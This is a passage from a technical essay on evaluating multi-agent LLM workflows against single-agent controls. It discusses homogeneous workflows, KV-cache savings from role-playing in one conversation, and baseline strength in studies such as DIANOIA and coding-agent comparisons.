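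Every answer follows from the problem text by arithmetic, so the Bayes risk is zero and the whole improvement is a reduction in excess risk. The improvement shows how large that reduction can be with the evidence unchanged. But the expert's team differs from the baseline in more than the number of agents. Its designers knew how the problems were built and wrote that knowledge into the workflow, and the program took over planning and comparison, which a model might get wrong. A matched control would give one agent the same steps and the same program, and let it clear its context between investors. If that agent also scored about 96, the improvement would be due to the decomposition rather than the use of several agents.

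### One agent in every role

*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (January 2026) examines this kind of control. It calls a workflow homogeneous if all its agents run on the same base model and differ only in their instructions, tools and positions in the workflow. One model can then take every role in a single conversation. For example, it receives the planner's instructions and writes a plan, then receives the worker's instructions and writes a draft. Anchan and Sen report that a single agent working this way matched the homogeneous workflows.

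Having one agent play every role in a single conversation can also save computation. As a model reads, it stores intermediate results for each token in a KV cache, which it can reuse in later turns. Suppose the patch team shares a file of 10,000 tokens and each agent writes 500. If the planner, worker, critic and reviewer have separate contexts, they read about 42,000 tokens in total. One agent playing all four roles reads the file once, plus short instructions for each role. Separate agents can sometimes get the same saving if their prompts begin with identical text and the provider reuses the stored results. Agents on different models can't, because one model can't use another's stored results.

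Running every role in one conversation is a practical counterpart of the simulation argument behind Proposition 6, but it does not copy the team exactly. The critic's turn includes the planner's and worker's reasoning in its context, while a separate critic would receive only the draft. The shared conversation avoids handoff losses, but it gives up the short context and any benefit of a reviewer who did not write the work. An exact copy would have to clear the context before each role, which would make its calls the same as the team's. For homogeneous workflows, much of the dispute is therefore about what information each call should receive.

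A weak baseline can also make a team look good when both use the same amount of computation. In *DIANOIA* (2026), self-consistency, which takes a vote among one model's samples, stopped improving at about 77.2 percent beyond 15 samples, while Mixture-of-Agents, whose layers of agents rewrite and combine earlier answers, reached 84.2 percent. Since more votes add little after that point, matching the team's computation with votes alone would understate what one model can do. A stronger control would have the single model read its own 15 drafts and write a better one. If the layers contain different models, the mixture may also have evidence that no single member has, in which case the comparison no longer meets the first condition, equal information.

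In coding, Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two models working together did worse than one alone. Most models in the controlled comparisons are now well behind the leading ones. Vals AI's test of GPT 6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 is more recent, but it didn't match costs, and the teams' extra spending may explain the one significant difference it found.
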